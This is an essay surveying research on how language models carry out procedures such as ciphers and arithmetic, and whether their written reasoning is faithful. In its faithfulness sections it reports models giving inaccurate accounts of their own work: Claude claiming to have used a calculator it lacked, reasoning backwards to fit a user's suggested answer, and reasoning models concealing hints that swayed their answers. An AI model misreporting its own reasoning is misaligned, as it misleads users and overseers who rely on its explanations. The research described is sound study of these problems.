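A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to about 690. A small improvement on single steps, hardly visible in an ordinary test, can therefore make a large difference on a long task.

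The formula assumes that p stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that it fell as the task went on. The more wrong totals they inserted into the earlier part of the conversation, the more mistakes the model made at step 100. They call this self-conditioning, and Prabhakar and colleagues used the same term when GPT-4's own decoded letters helped it reach the right word. The mechanism is probably similar in both cases. A model trained to continue text will tend to continue a record full of errors with another error. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not.

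The researchers also named many words at once and measured how many steps each model could complete with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, none of the large models they tried could complete more than six. The results for reasoning models were very different. The last column shows the error rate per step that they would imply if every step were equally likely to go wrong.

| Model | Steps completed | Implied errors |
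|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

Adding a list of numbers is easier than solving the Tower of Hanoi in one respect, because a model can add parts of the list separately, whereas each disk move depends on the moves before it. Even so, few people would add 2,176 numbers by hand without a mistake, and nobody would conclude from one wrong total that the person who got it didn't understand addition.

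### Slips and unused rules

For long procedures, the comparison with people seems fair. The models state the rule and apply it correctly many times before they go wrong, and better models apply the same rule correctly for longer. Sinha and colleagues note that people, unlike the models, usually get better at a task as they repeat it. People can also check their work, whereas models in Panda and colleagues' test almost never corrected a wrong first answer later in the same response. These differences matter to anyone who relies on the results, but they are weak evidence about whether a model has grasped the rule.

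The decimal comparison takes only one or two steps, so small risks of error can't add up in the same way. An error rate of one in a thousand would make such a mistake very rare, yet two leading models made it on a question that a ten-year-old can answer. Schoolchildren do often choose 9.11, because 11 is more than 9, but those children usually can't explain the correct method either. Claude could explain it and apply it to the same two numbers. GPT-4o's potemkin about the word that should rhyme with "out" is similar, because GPT-4o could also state the rule and recognise the violation.

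These models knew the rule and could apply it, but they didn't use it when asked the question. Something else determined their answer, perhaps the many texts in which 9.11 is a date or a version number. This is more than an ordinary slip, because knowing when a rule applies is part of understanding it. A pupil who recites the rule for decimals but doesn't think of it when comparing two decimals has understood it only partly. A questioner can check whether a model has this problem by asking it to write the digits side by side. If the model then gets every such comparison right, it lacked only the prompt to use what it knew. If it still fails on short cases, the stated rule wasn't guiding its answers at all.

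### Running the procedure as code

A model that can write a program doesn't have to carry out the procedure itself. Lawsen asked several models to write a Lua function that prints the solution to the fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. They were right nearly every time and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Ben Slama and Armetta found in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* that handing simple calculations to an outside program often gave 100% accuracy, although the model had trouble when one call depended on another.

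For the shift cipher, the change would be just as large. A program that applies the decoding rule decodes rot-12 as reliably as rot-13, and "xcbrouw" as reliably as "mariner". If the model reported the program's output unchanged, its accuracy would no longer depend on how familiar the shift was or how likely the word was.

Shojaee and colleagues excluded programs from their tests because they wanted to study the reasoning itself. They compare a model that uses a program to a student who complains about integrating by hand when software can do it, even though the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. They add that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model that writes a correct one may be reciting it.

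The second point is stronger, and testing the model on a new rule would address it. A questioner could describe a cipher in which the shift grows by two after every vowel, and ask for a program that decodes it. A model that succeeds has stated the procedure more exactly than it could in ordinary English, because the program must handle every case and anyone can run it on new messages. This would be good evidence that the model had grasped the rule, but no evidence that it could decode a message unaided. Similarly, the student needs understanding to set up the right integral, and a teacher who wants to test that can allow the software.

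Programs can't do all of a model's reasoning. Sinha and colleagues point out that many steps in ordinary reasoning are too vague to program, and that calling the right tools in the right order is itself a procedure that a model can get wrong. The model also has to recognize when it needs a program. Any programming language can be used to check that 9.9 is greater than 9.11, but a model that is already confident that 9.11 is greater may never run the comparison.

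## Models trained to reason, and harder ciphers

The decoding experiments of 2023 and 2024 used the prompt to control whether a model wrote out its steps. This became harder in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught o1 to break hard steps into easier ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when the first one fails. The model does this in a long chain of text before it replies, even when the prompt doesn't ask for steps.

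Experimenters therefore can no longer rule out intermediate steps by asking for only the answer. OpenAI also chose to show users only a summary of the chain of thought, so outsiders can't compare each written letter with the final answer, as Prabhakar and colleagues did with GPT-4. Even fast models may reason first. In Sweigart's rot-13 test, OpenAI's Instant 5.2 spent seven seconds "thinking" before it replied.

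### Settings in place of prompts

Experimenters can still vary how much some models reason, but they do it with a setting. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by the FlagEval Team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, includes 19 short coded messages. The prompt presented each message as a note from a friend and asked for help decoding it, without naming the code. Each model tried every message four times.

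| Model | Reasoning off or minimal | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30% | 34% |

GPT-5's 91% is for its medium setting. It scored 86% on low and did no better on high than on medium. Each message counts for about five percentage points, so Qwen's gain could easily be chance, but GPT-5's could not. The first column is not quite a standard-prompt condition. On some word puzzles in the same report, the FlagEval team noticed that models with reasoning switched off often listed possibilities at great length in the reply itself.

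Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed over 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that step-by-step prompting helped mainly with mathematics and logic, and much less elsewhere. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, writing out steps lowered models' accuracy on tasks such as visual recognition and sorting items by a pattern that has exceptions. People also tend to do worse on these tasks when they put their thinking into words.

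A June 2025 report from the Wharton School, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, measured the effect of asking models for steps. For models not trained to reason, asking raised average accuracy a little but made the answers more variable. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took longer. This doesn't conflict with GPT-5's results in the table. Reasoning models write steps without being asked, so the steps can still make a large difference even when asking for them doesn't help.

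### Finding a rule from one example

OpenAI introduced o1-preview with a cipher that was much harder than rot-13 because the prompt didn't state the rule. Instead, it gave one solved example, in which "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" stands for "Think step by step", and asked the model to decode a longer message. The Swedish version of the announcement, *Lära sig resonera med LLM:er* (2024), reproduces the whole exchange in English.

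The model noticed that each coded word was exactly twice as long as the original, and guessed that each pair of letters stood for one letter. It then had to work out how "oy" could become T. With A as 1 and Z as 26, o is 15, y is 25 and T is 20. Adding the two numbers gave 40, and wrapping 40 round the alphabet gave 14, which is N. Then it tried the average:

(15 + 25) / 2 = 20, which is T.

The next pair, "fj", gave (6 + 10) / 2 = 8, which is H. The model checked the rule against the rest of the example, then used it to decode the message as "There are three R's in strawberry".

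The model could not have done this by remembering which pair stood for which letter, because 19 of the 27 pairs in the message don't appear in the example. The letter T, for instance, is written as "oy", "qw" and "nz" in the example, and also as "su" in the message. The model had found a general rule and extended it to new cases, which is one of the abilities in the working definition of understanding.

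The model first counted 22 letters in the last coded word, which left the final z without a partner, and its reasoning included the option of letting two pairs overlap. It eventually numbered the letters one by one and found 20.

GPT-4o got the same puzzle and also wrote steps. It split the message into its six words, said that the letters might follow a pattern, and asked for more information about the code. The important difference was that o1-preview used its steps to propose specific rules, test them and drop the ones that failed. However, OpenAI chose this puzzle to advertise its model, and a single success doesn't show how often the model would fail.

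More examples don't necessarily help a model that has to answer without writing out steps. Musawi and Lu told GPT-4o the shift, gave it fifty solved examples that covered every letter of the alphabet, and asked for only the text. At shifts of 6, 9 and 12, it did hardly any better than with no examples.

### Likely messages and familiar shifts

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their earlier tests on o1-preview. It decoded 92% of the shift-cipher messages in the most likely group but only 47% in the least likely. It also used more tokens on the unlikely ones. (OpenAI hid the chain but reported its length.)

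The effect of familiar shifts had shrunk much more. GPT-4 had decoded about half of the ordinary sentences in rot-13 and almost none in rot-12, whereas o1-preview did about equally well on both. McCoy and colleagues suspected that these sentences were now too easy to reveal a difference, so they tried less likely ones, and o1-preview then did better in rot-13 than in rot-12. Even where its accuracy was almost the same, it used far more tokens on rot-12. A person would also take longer with an unfamiliar shift, so the extra tokens are not a sign of misunderstanding. The lower accuracy on unlikely messages is harder to reconcile with understanding the cipher.

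McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why reasoning models still favour likely text. Any system trained to predict text may favour likely words as it writes. A reasoning model may also compare several possible chains and choose the one whose answer looks most plausible. Other models' written steps support the second idea. When Musawi and Lu gave nonsense words to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, it repeatedly wrote that its decoded text might be wrong and often reached the length limit without answering. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote that its output made no sense in English, but it went on to decode the text correctly.

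This habit is sensible for a real message, because gibberish usually means the decoder made a mistake, but a test with random strings penalises it. A low score on such strings is therefore weaker evidence that a reasoning model doesn't grasp the cipher than it was for GPT-4, at least if the chain shows that the model found the right letters and then doubted them.

R1 also failed at encoding, where the output should be gibberish, so doubt about gibberish doesn't explain that failure. In February 2025, Musawi and Lu asked it five times to encode a single phrase, "rakibo zlmqwe", with a shift of 3, which gives "udnler coptzh". All five answers were wrong. Four had two neighbouring letters swapped, and the fifth had one wrong letter. R1 could write correct intermediate steps and still get the final answer wrong, as GPT-4 often had.

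Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, looked for preferred shifts in a different way. They showed three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. A random string is equally compatible with all 26 shifts (counting zero), so any preference must come from the model. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each shift and compared it with the probability of one reference shift:

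yᵢₖ = log(probability of shift k / probability of the reference shift), for string i.

They assumed that each yᵢₖ was a fixed preference uₖ plus random noise. In this simple case, their estimate of the preference works out as

uₖ = (y₁ₖ + y₂ₖ + … + yₘₖ) / (m + τσ²),

where m is the number of strings, σ² is the variance of the noise, and τ measures how strongly the method assumes at the outset that all shifts are equally likely. With many strings, this is almost exactly the average of the y values. Converting the estimates back into probabilities gives the model's preferred shifts.

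None of the three models gave all shifts equal probability. Google's two Gemma 3 models favoured a few shifts, mostly small ones, and the larger model strongly favoured one. Cheng and colleagues think this may reflect Caesar's traditional shift of 3. Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its probability more evenly and gave more of it to large shifts.

These preferences may have little to do with ciphers. Small numbers are common in all kinds of text, and a model might favour them whenever it has to name a number. Asking the same models for any number from 0 to 25, without mentioning a cipher, would help test this. The experiment still shows that a model can favour an answer before it has any evidence, which would matter most when the evidence is hard for it to use. But the models had at most four billion parameters, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would still give their preferred shift when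 a real message pointed to another.

### Nine ciphers without their names

In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) built a larger test of whether models can work out a rule from examples. They wrote 262 texts that people might want to encrypt, such as a sentence with someone's passport number, and encrypted each with nine ciphers, making 2,358 problems. The model was given three solved examples and had to decode a new text without being told which cipher had been used. An answer counted only if every character was right.

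| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | 83% | 60% | 73% |
| Atbash (A becomes Z, B becomes Y, and so on) | 75% | 79% | 59% |
| Text written backwards | 64% | 15% | 11% |
| Averaged pairs, as in OpenAI's puzzle | 5% | 50% | 24% |
| Vigenère (a keyword changes the shift at each letter) | 2% | 7% | under 1% |
| All nine ciphers | 45% | 41% | 26% |

Most ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o, scored below 10% overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, although it was not trained as a reasoning model. It did well on old, widely described ciphers and badly on averaged pairs, which few web pages would have explained. OpenAI's demonstration lacked an error rate, and o1's success on averaged pairs supplies one, although the texts in this test were longer and came with more examples.

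The strangest result is that both reasoning models did much worse than Claude on text written backwards, a very simple cipher. Li and colleagues sorted the errors and found that reasoning models made more mistakes than chat models in the reasoning itself, often on the easier ciphers, perhaps because they looked for something more complicated. Chat models more often left out, added or rearranged words. Both kinds made many mistakes with names, which are hard to guess from context.

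Some of the models' answers contained synonyms of the right words, which no mistake in shifting letters could produce. A model that writes "purchased" for "bought" has worked out part of the message and filled in the rest from its meaning. When Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 most predictable texts to make context less helpful, Claude's score fell from 59% to 25%, and that of o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, fell from 24% to 6%.

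Naming the cipher in the prompt raised R1's score by about 32 points and o1-mini's by 14, but Claude's by only 5. Li and colleagues conclude that chat models depend on surface patterns while reasoning models make good use of guidance. A simpler explanation for Claude's small gain is that it may already have recognised most of the ciphers it could decode. R1's large gain suggests that it often knew how to decode a cipher but had failed to identify it. Someone who scored only the final answers would have mistaken that failure for an inability to decode.

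Longer texts also lowered most scores. Accuracy for o1 fell from 48% on texts of about 70 characters to 34% on texts of about 180. Li and colleagues call this a length bias, but a longer text also gives more chances for small slips. If such slips had caused all of o1's failures, at the same rate per character, its accuracy on the long texts would have fallen to about 15%. Most of the failures probably happened because o1 didn't work out the cipher, which would have spoiled a text of any length.

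*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) found a similar split between familiar and unfamiliar codes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 98% of texts in rot-3 and 96% in Morse code, but none in Bacon's cipher, which writes each letter as a group of five As and Bs. The paper concludes that models can decode only methods that were common in their training data, which is too broad. The test included AES, a modern standard that nobody is expected to break without the key, so failing at it isn't evidence of how well a model generalises. The test also limited each reply to 1,536 tokens, which left little room to work through 300 characters of Bacon's cipher. o1's results on averaged pairs are also hard to explain if models can decode only what they have often seen.

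### What newer models can do

CipherBank's leading models date from 2024, so its top score of 45% is almost certainly too low for current models. On the FlagEval team's 19 coded messages, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored 84% and 88%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 17 in a single trial in late 2025. The FlagEval team concluded that its set of text problems had become too easy and decided to stop updating it. The scores can't be compared directly with CipherBank's, because the messages were short and some of the text problems had been on the web for months by then, but they leave little doubt that models have improved at deciphering.

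Some ciphers were still too hard for models in 2026. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) studied how models, mainly GPT-5.1, learn languages from a prompt. They disguised ten languages, including French and Turkish, by swapping letters according to a fixed table, and told the model that the result was a new language. To check that the model couldn't simply undo the disguise, they also asked it to do so, giving it explicit step-by-step instructions, and it failed.

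This is a much harder problem than a shift cipher. There are only 25 shifts to try, but even if vowels are exchanged only with vowels and consonants with consonants, a 26-letter alphabet with five vowels allows

5! × 21! ≈ 6 × 10²¹

different tables. People do solve such puzzles in newspapers, usually by looking for common letters and short words, but they know which language to expect. Bafna and colleagues also had no reason to search for a prompt that would work, since their method depended on the disguise holding. The failure is a useful reminder that instructions to work in steps don't help a model much if it can't find the key.

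Researchers now test models on a much harder task, breaking cryptographic schemes. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), an AI agent gets two attempts at each task and succeeds if either produces a working attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 broke 86% of the schemes in the first tier, and the weakest of the five models, the open-weight GLM-5.2, broke 65%. In the second tier, Mythos 5 broke 36% of the easiest scaled-down versions and 9% of the full-strength ones. Two other models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, have no scores because their safeguards blocked the test. Like the paused chat in Sweigart's experiment, the missing scores are not evidence of inability.

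Finding an attack is a different skill from decoding a message letter by letter, so these scores don't show how reliably the same models would decode a shift cipher.

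## Whether a model's explanation describes how it got its answer

When o1-preview solved OpenAI's cipher, its written steps looked like a record of how it found the rule. If such steps are accurate, someone testing a model can read them to see whether it used the concept. Researchers call written steps or explanations faithful to the degree that they match the process that produced the answer.

A model's answer may depend on the steps it writes. GPT-4, for example, could decode most words only after writing out the letters. A model may also reach an answer first and then write steps that lead to it, or answer at once and explain its method only when asked. The text can look the same in all three cases, so researchers need experiments to tell them apart.

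### Cutting and corrupting the steps

The most direct way to find out whether an answer depends on the steps is to change the steps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter chat model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The model wrote out steps, usually in three to six sentences, for questions from eight multiple-choice tests. In one experiment, they cut the steps off after each sentence and had the model answer from what was left. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

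In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's steps, it calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. It had followed the altered steps, even though the correct option was slightly closer to 6%.

To compare the tests, let S(f) be the share of answers that stay the same when the model sees only a fraction f of its steps. The score is the area above this curve:

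score = 1 − ∫₀¹ S(f) df.

A score of 0 means that shortening the steps never changed the answer. Lanham and colleagues calculated a similar score for the planted mistakes. The table gives the results for four of the tests.

| Test | Steps cut | Mistake added | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
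| Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The steps changed more than 60% of the answers in algebra but fewer than 10% on easy science questions. In logic, they often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The model could already answer 96% of the easy science questions, so the steps had little to change, but they may still have correctly described why the answer was right. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that steps written after the answer is settled can be faithful. They still concluded that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tests, because writing steps changed fewer of those models' answers. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions this measure because a model that gets more questions right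 at the first attempt will change fewer answers, whether or not its steps are faithful.

Models may rely more on their steps when a task is split into small parts. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that corrupting the steps changed the answer much more often when the model had split the question into subquestions. But steps can affect an answer without fully explaining it. For example, GPT-4 gave correct rot-13 answers after getting letters wrong in its steps.

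### Training on the wrong steps

Steps can also help when they have nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze of 30 by 30 squares. Most of the training examples gave the path after a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had found it. A* repeatedly explores the square with the lowest value of

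f = g + h,

where g is the distance from the start and h is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. Because the algorithm has exact rules, a program could check every line that a model wrote, which nobody can do with ordinary prose.

A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the kind it had seen in training. A model also trained on correct A* records solved 79.9%, and one trained on swapped records, where each maze came with the record for a different maze, solved 83.3%. On cave-like mazes, models trained on that kind solved 56.2% with correct records and 89.1% with swapped ones.

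The swapped records still had the right format and contained general information about mazes, so the models may have learned something from them. The records also gave the models many more passes through their layers before writing the path, much as filler dots did for the small transformer that Pfau and colleagues trained. The results don't separate these benefits, but they show that better accuracy alone doesn't prove that a model uses its steps the way a reader would expect.

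Models may still use meaningful steps when they have them. A model trained on swapped records had to learn to find the path without relying on the records' content, but a model trained on correct records could have learned to use it. To find out, someone would have to corrupt the second model's steps during the test, the method Lanham and colleagues used.

Valmeekam and colleagues also found that models trained on correct records could write an invalid record and still give a correct path. On the mazes with the longest records, which were longer than any in training, only 51.8% of the correct paths followed a valid record. They conclude that the model had learned the algorithm's style but not its mechanism. However, a single error made a record invalid, and records of this length contain about 850 operations, so one error per 1,300 operations would produce that figure. The better evidence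 for their conclusion is that the model found a correct path in only 16.2% of these mazes.

Reinforcement learning didn't reliably make the steps more accurate. In the cave-like mazes, it raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those correct paths that came after a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Developers train reasoning models in a broadly similar way, by rewarding correct final answers, so a model that gets better answers this way won't necessarily write more accurate steps. The maze models were tiny and had a single task, so the numbers may not carry over.

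### Planting a hint

To check whether a model's steps leave out the real reason for its answer, an experimenter has to know that reason, and one way to know it is to plant it in the prompt. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that favoured a particular answer, for example by attributing it to an expert. The models' answers followed the bias, but their steps gave other reasons. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models. When a hint had influenced the answer, the steps acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

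*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes these earlier experiments and repeats the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 exam questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option, then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the model's steps acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

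| Hint | Answers influenced | Acknowledged in the steps |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

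Across the five hints, the models acknowledged the hints 69.7% of the time, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

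A faithfulness rate is hard to interpret unless we know how the researchers measured it, because the result depends heavily on the judge. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models. By this method, the tested models acknowledged the professor in 97.3% of cases instead of 53.9%. The two methods probably differ in how they treat steps that mention the professor's opinion but then present the answer as the result of independent work.

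Some of the apparent omissions may also come from models switching answers by chance. In a sixth condition, Young gave no verbal hint and only moved the chosen wrong option to the top of the list. The models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 attempts. If the same number of switches happened by chance with the earlier-conversation hint, that hint had no effect in 186 of its 650 cases, and there was no influence for the steps to mention. Excluding those cases would raise the rate at which the steps mentioned the hint from 35.5% to about 50%. This estimate is rough because moving the options could itself have influenced the models.

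*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects more generally that steps can be faithful without mentioning the hint. They may be incomplete without being false, just as a pupil might truthfully describe checking an answer but leave out that a friend suggested it. The omission still matters to anyone testing for understanding, because the steps make it look as if the pupil or model reached the answer using the concept alone.

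Users often see only the final reply, which is less informative than the steps. In Young's experiment, words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their replies. Young calls this suppression, but replies to multiple-choice questions may omit the hint simply because they are short. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 11.8% of cases where a model followed a misleading hint, neither the reasoning nor the reply acknowledged the hint.

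### Working backwards from an answer

In hint experiments, researchers infer what happened inside a model from changes in its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of the network out of "features", units that tend to become active for a recognisable concept, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. They traced how the features affected one another, then tested some of these connections by suppressing features in the original model.

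When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the square root of 64, which matched its written steps. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation. In a third problem, Claude had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user mentioned having worked out the answer by hand as 4. Claude's features worked backwards from 4, dividing it by 5 to get 0.8, and it then wrote 0.8 as the cosine. (The true value is about 0.755.)

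The researchers checked this by changing the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Claude's steps changed so that they still ended at the suggested answer. In the square-root problem, Claude found that the root of 64 was 8 whatever the user suggested. The cosine steps were therefore written to fit an answer, although a reader who saw only the text could not have known this.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

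Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. They found two main pathways working in parallel:

- One estimated the size of the answer. Its features responded to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and indicated a sum near 92.
- The other worked out the last digit. Its features responded to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, and indicated a sum ending in 5.

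Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had found a different one. They traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same features as before.

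Part of Claude's account is accurate, since it did combine the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found nothing that corresponded to carrying the 1. Without a carry, the tens digits would give 80, and the estimate near 92 put the answer in the nineties. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding numbers internally.

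Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small part of what the model does. They can't rule out that Claude also carried the 1 in some way they didn't detect. The question was also ambiguous, because "How did you get that?" can be a request to show that the answer is right, and Claude's reply does show that. But the reply left out the estimate that the researchers found, so it is at best an incomplete account of how Claude got its answer.

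### Can models report their own computations?

It is hard to test whether a model's explanation describes how it got its answer. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that a true explanation and a merely plausible one will get the same score unless the tester knows what happened inside the model. Researchers have therefore given models new internal properties and then asked the models about them.

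Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people. One was a Macbeth who was shopping for a flat. Each person had five randomly chosen weights, for qualities such as ceiling height, and always preferred the option with the higher total:

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each x is an option's score for one quality and each w is the weight given to it. The models saw only the choices, never the weights. When asked in new conversations how much each quality mattered, they gave weights that correlated with those they actually used, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the training on choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't just guessing what most people want.

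Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models further on correct reports for half of the imaginary people and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, so the reports accounted for a little over half of the variation in the weights. The researchers leave open whether the models produced these reports by introspection. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught a model to describe Macbeth's preferences. If so, it could have described them without observing how it made any particular choice.

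Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what made particular features active inside Llama 3.1 8B. After training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing its own features. Qwen3-8B, from another company, scored 70.3 when trained to describe the same features, and a larger Llama scored 74.1 at best. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has special access to its own workings. But the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, so a similar model seems able to describe the features as well as the model itself can.

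Other researchers have changed a model's internal state directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and told the model that someone might have injected a thought. The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

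Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass this test by detecting that something was unusual, without recognising that anyone had changed its internal state. They added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four models with downloadable weights often mistook this for an injection, even when instructed to distinguish the two. They couldn't repeat the test on the original Claude model, so their result doesn't show that Claude would make the same mistake. But even a model that could reliably detect an injection might be unable to explain how it adds two numbers.

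*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed on whether models have access to how they reach their answers. The best results so far come from models trained to report on particular properties, and those results give little reason to trust an ordinary model's account of how it reached an answer.

### When the account is wrong but the answer is right

People also misreport how they think. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Someone who says they carried the 1, when they had estimated the total and checked the last digit, may still understand addition. Under the working definition of understanding, explaining a concept such as addition or the shift cipher doesn't require an accurate report of one's own mental processes.

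Claude's account is weak evidence for or against its grasp of addition, because Claude could have produced it by imitating textbooks, whatever method it used for the sum. The account does show that Claude can state the carrying method and apply it to these two numbers in writing. Finding out how Claude added them internally requires other evidence.

Lindsey and colleagues looked at where else Claude used its features for addition. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also became active in a list of academic references, when Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Nothing in the reference mentioned addition. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998.

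Claude had recognised a case of addition that nobody had labelled as one, which is part of understanding the concept under the working definition. Its explanation about carrying the 1 would not have revealed this ability. Similarly, a model may say it decoded a rot-13 word by moving each letter back thirteen places. This shows that it can state the rule, but it could say the same after recognising the word. Whether internal evidence should count for more than correct answers is a philosophical question.

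## How much the questioner contributes in a dialogue

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers fixed their prompts in advance. In an ordinary dialogue, the questioner reacts to each answer and usually knows the right one. If a model decodes a word only after two or three further questions, the questioner may deserve some of the credit.

### The boy and the horse

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and asks an uneducated slave boy how to make a square with twice the area. The boy suggests doubling the side, but this gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. He then tries three feet, which gives nine. Socrates draws four of the original squares together, adds a diagonal to each, and asks about the figure the diagonals enclose. The boy sees that it contains four half-squares, while the original contains two, so it has twice the area. Socrates claims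 that he taught the boy nothing and only asked questions.

But Socrates supplied the diagonal, the idea the boy lacked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno* accepts that the questions are leading and that one of them shows the boy the answer, but argues that he still had to work out why the answer followed from things he already believed. That seems fair, although many of his replies are just "yes".

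The dialogue is fiction, but Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011), in *From ancient Greece to modern education*, asked educated adults and adolescents Socrates' fifty questions. Most of them made the same mistakes as the boy. After following the whole argument, almost half could not double a square of a different size. Evidently, people can answer every question in a proof and still be unable to use the proof again. Socrates similarly thinks the boy will have knowledge only after answering the same questions many times in different forms.

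Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to read and do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst reports that the horse correctly tapped the number on a card in 98% of tests when the questioner knew it and 8% when nobody present did. In another test, two people each whispered a number to Hans, who had to add them. He got 29 of 31 sums right when the questioners knew both numbers and 3 of 31 when they didn't.

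Wearing large blinders, Hans was right in 89% of tests when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst found that questioners unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number, so Hans only had to keep tapping until he saw that movement.

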